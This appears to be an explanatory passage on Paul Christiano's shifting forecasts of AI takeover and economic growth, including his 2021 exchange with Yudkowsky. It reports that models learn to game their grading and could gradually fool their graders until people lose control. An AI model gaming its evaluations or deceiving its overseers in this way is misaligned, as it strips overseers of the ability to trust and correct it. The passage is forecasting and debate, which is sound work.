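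In November 2026 Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) explains that the worry arises because companies reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading. In 2022 Christiano gave only a 25 percent chance that AI would transform the world by 2040, so he now expects extreme change much sooner.

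An earlier date is consistent with continuous progress, because AI that is already strong could become dangerous within three years by improving quickly but steadily. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that the risk from AI was almost unrelated to the speed of takeoff. People could watch every stage and still lose control if each new model were a little better than the last at fooling its graders.

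The date does make Christiano's forecast about output less likely to come true. A four-year doubling that finishes by the end of November 2029 would have to start by November 2025. World output has grown by only about 3 percent since then, so it would need to grow by about 25 percent a year for the next three years. A takeover might still come before either kind of doubling and leave the test undecided. But when Yudkowsky asked in 2021 what an early catastrophe would mean, Christiano answered that it would violate important assumptions behind his forecast, and that he would no longer have much confidence in the forecast.
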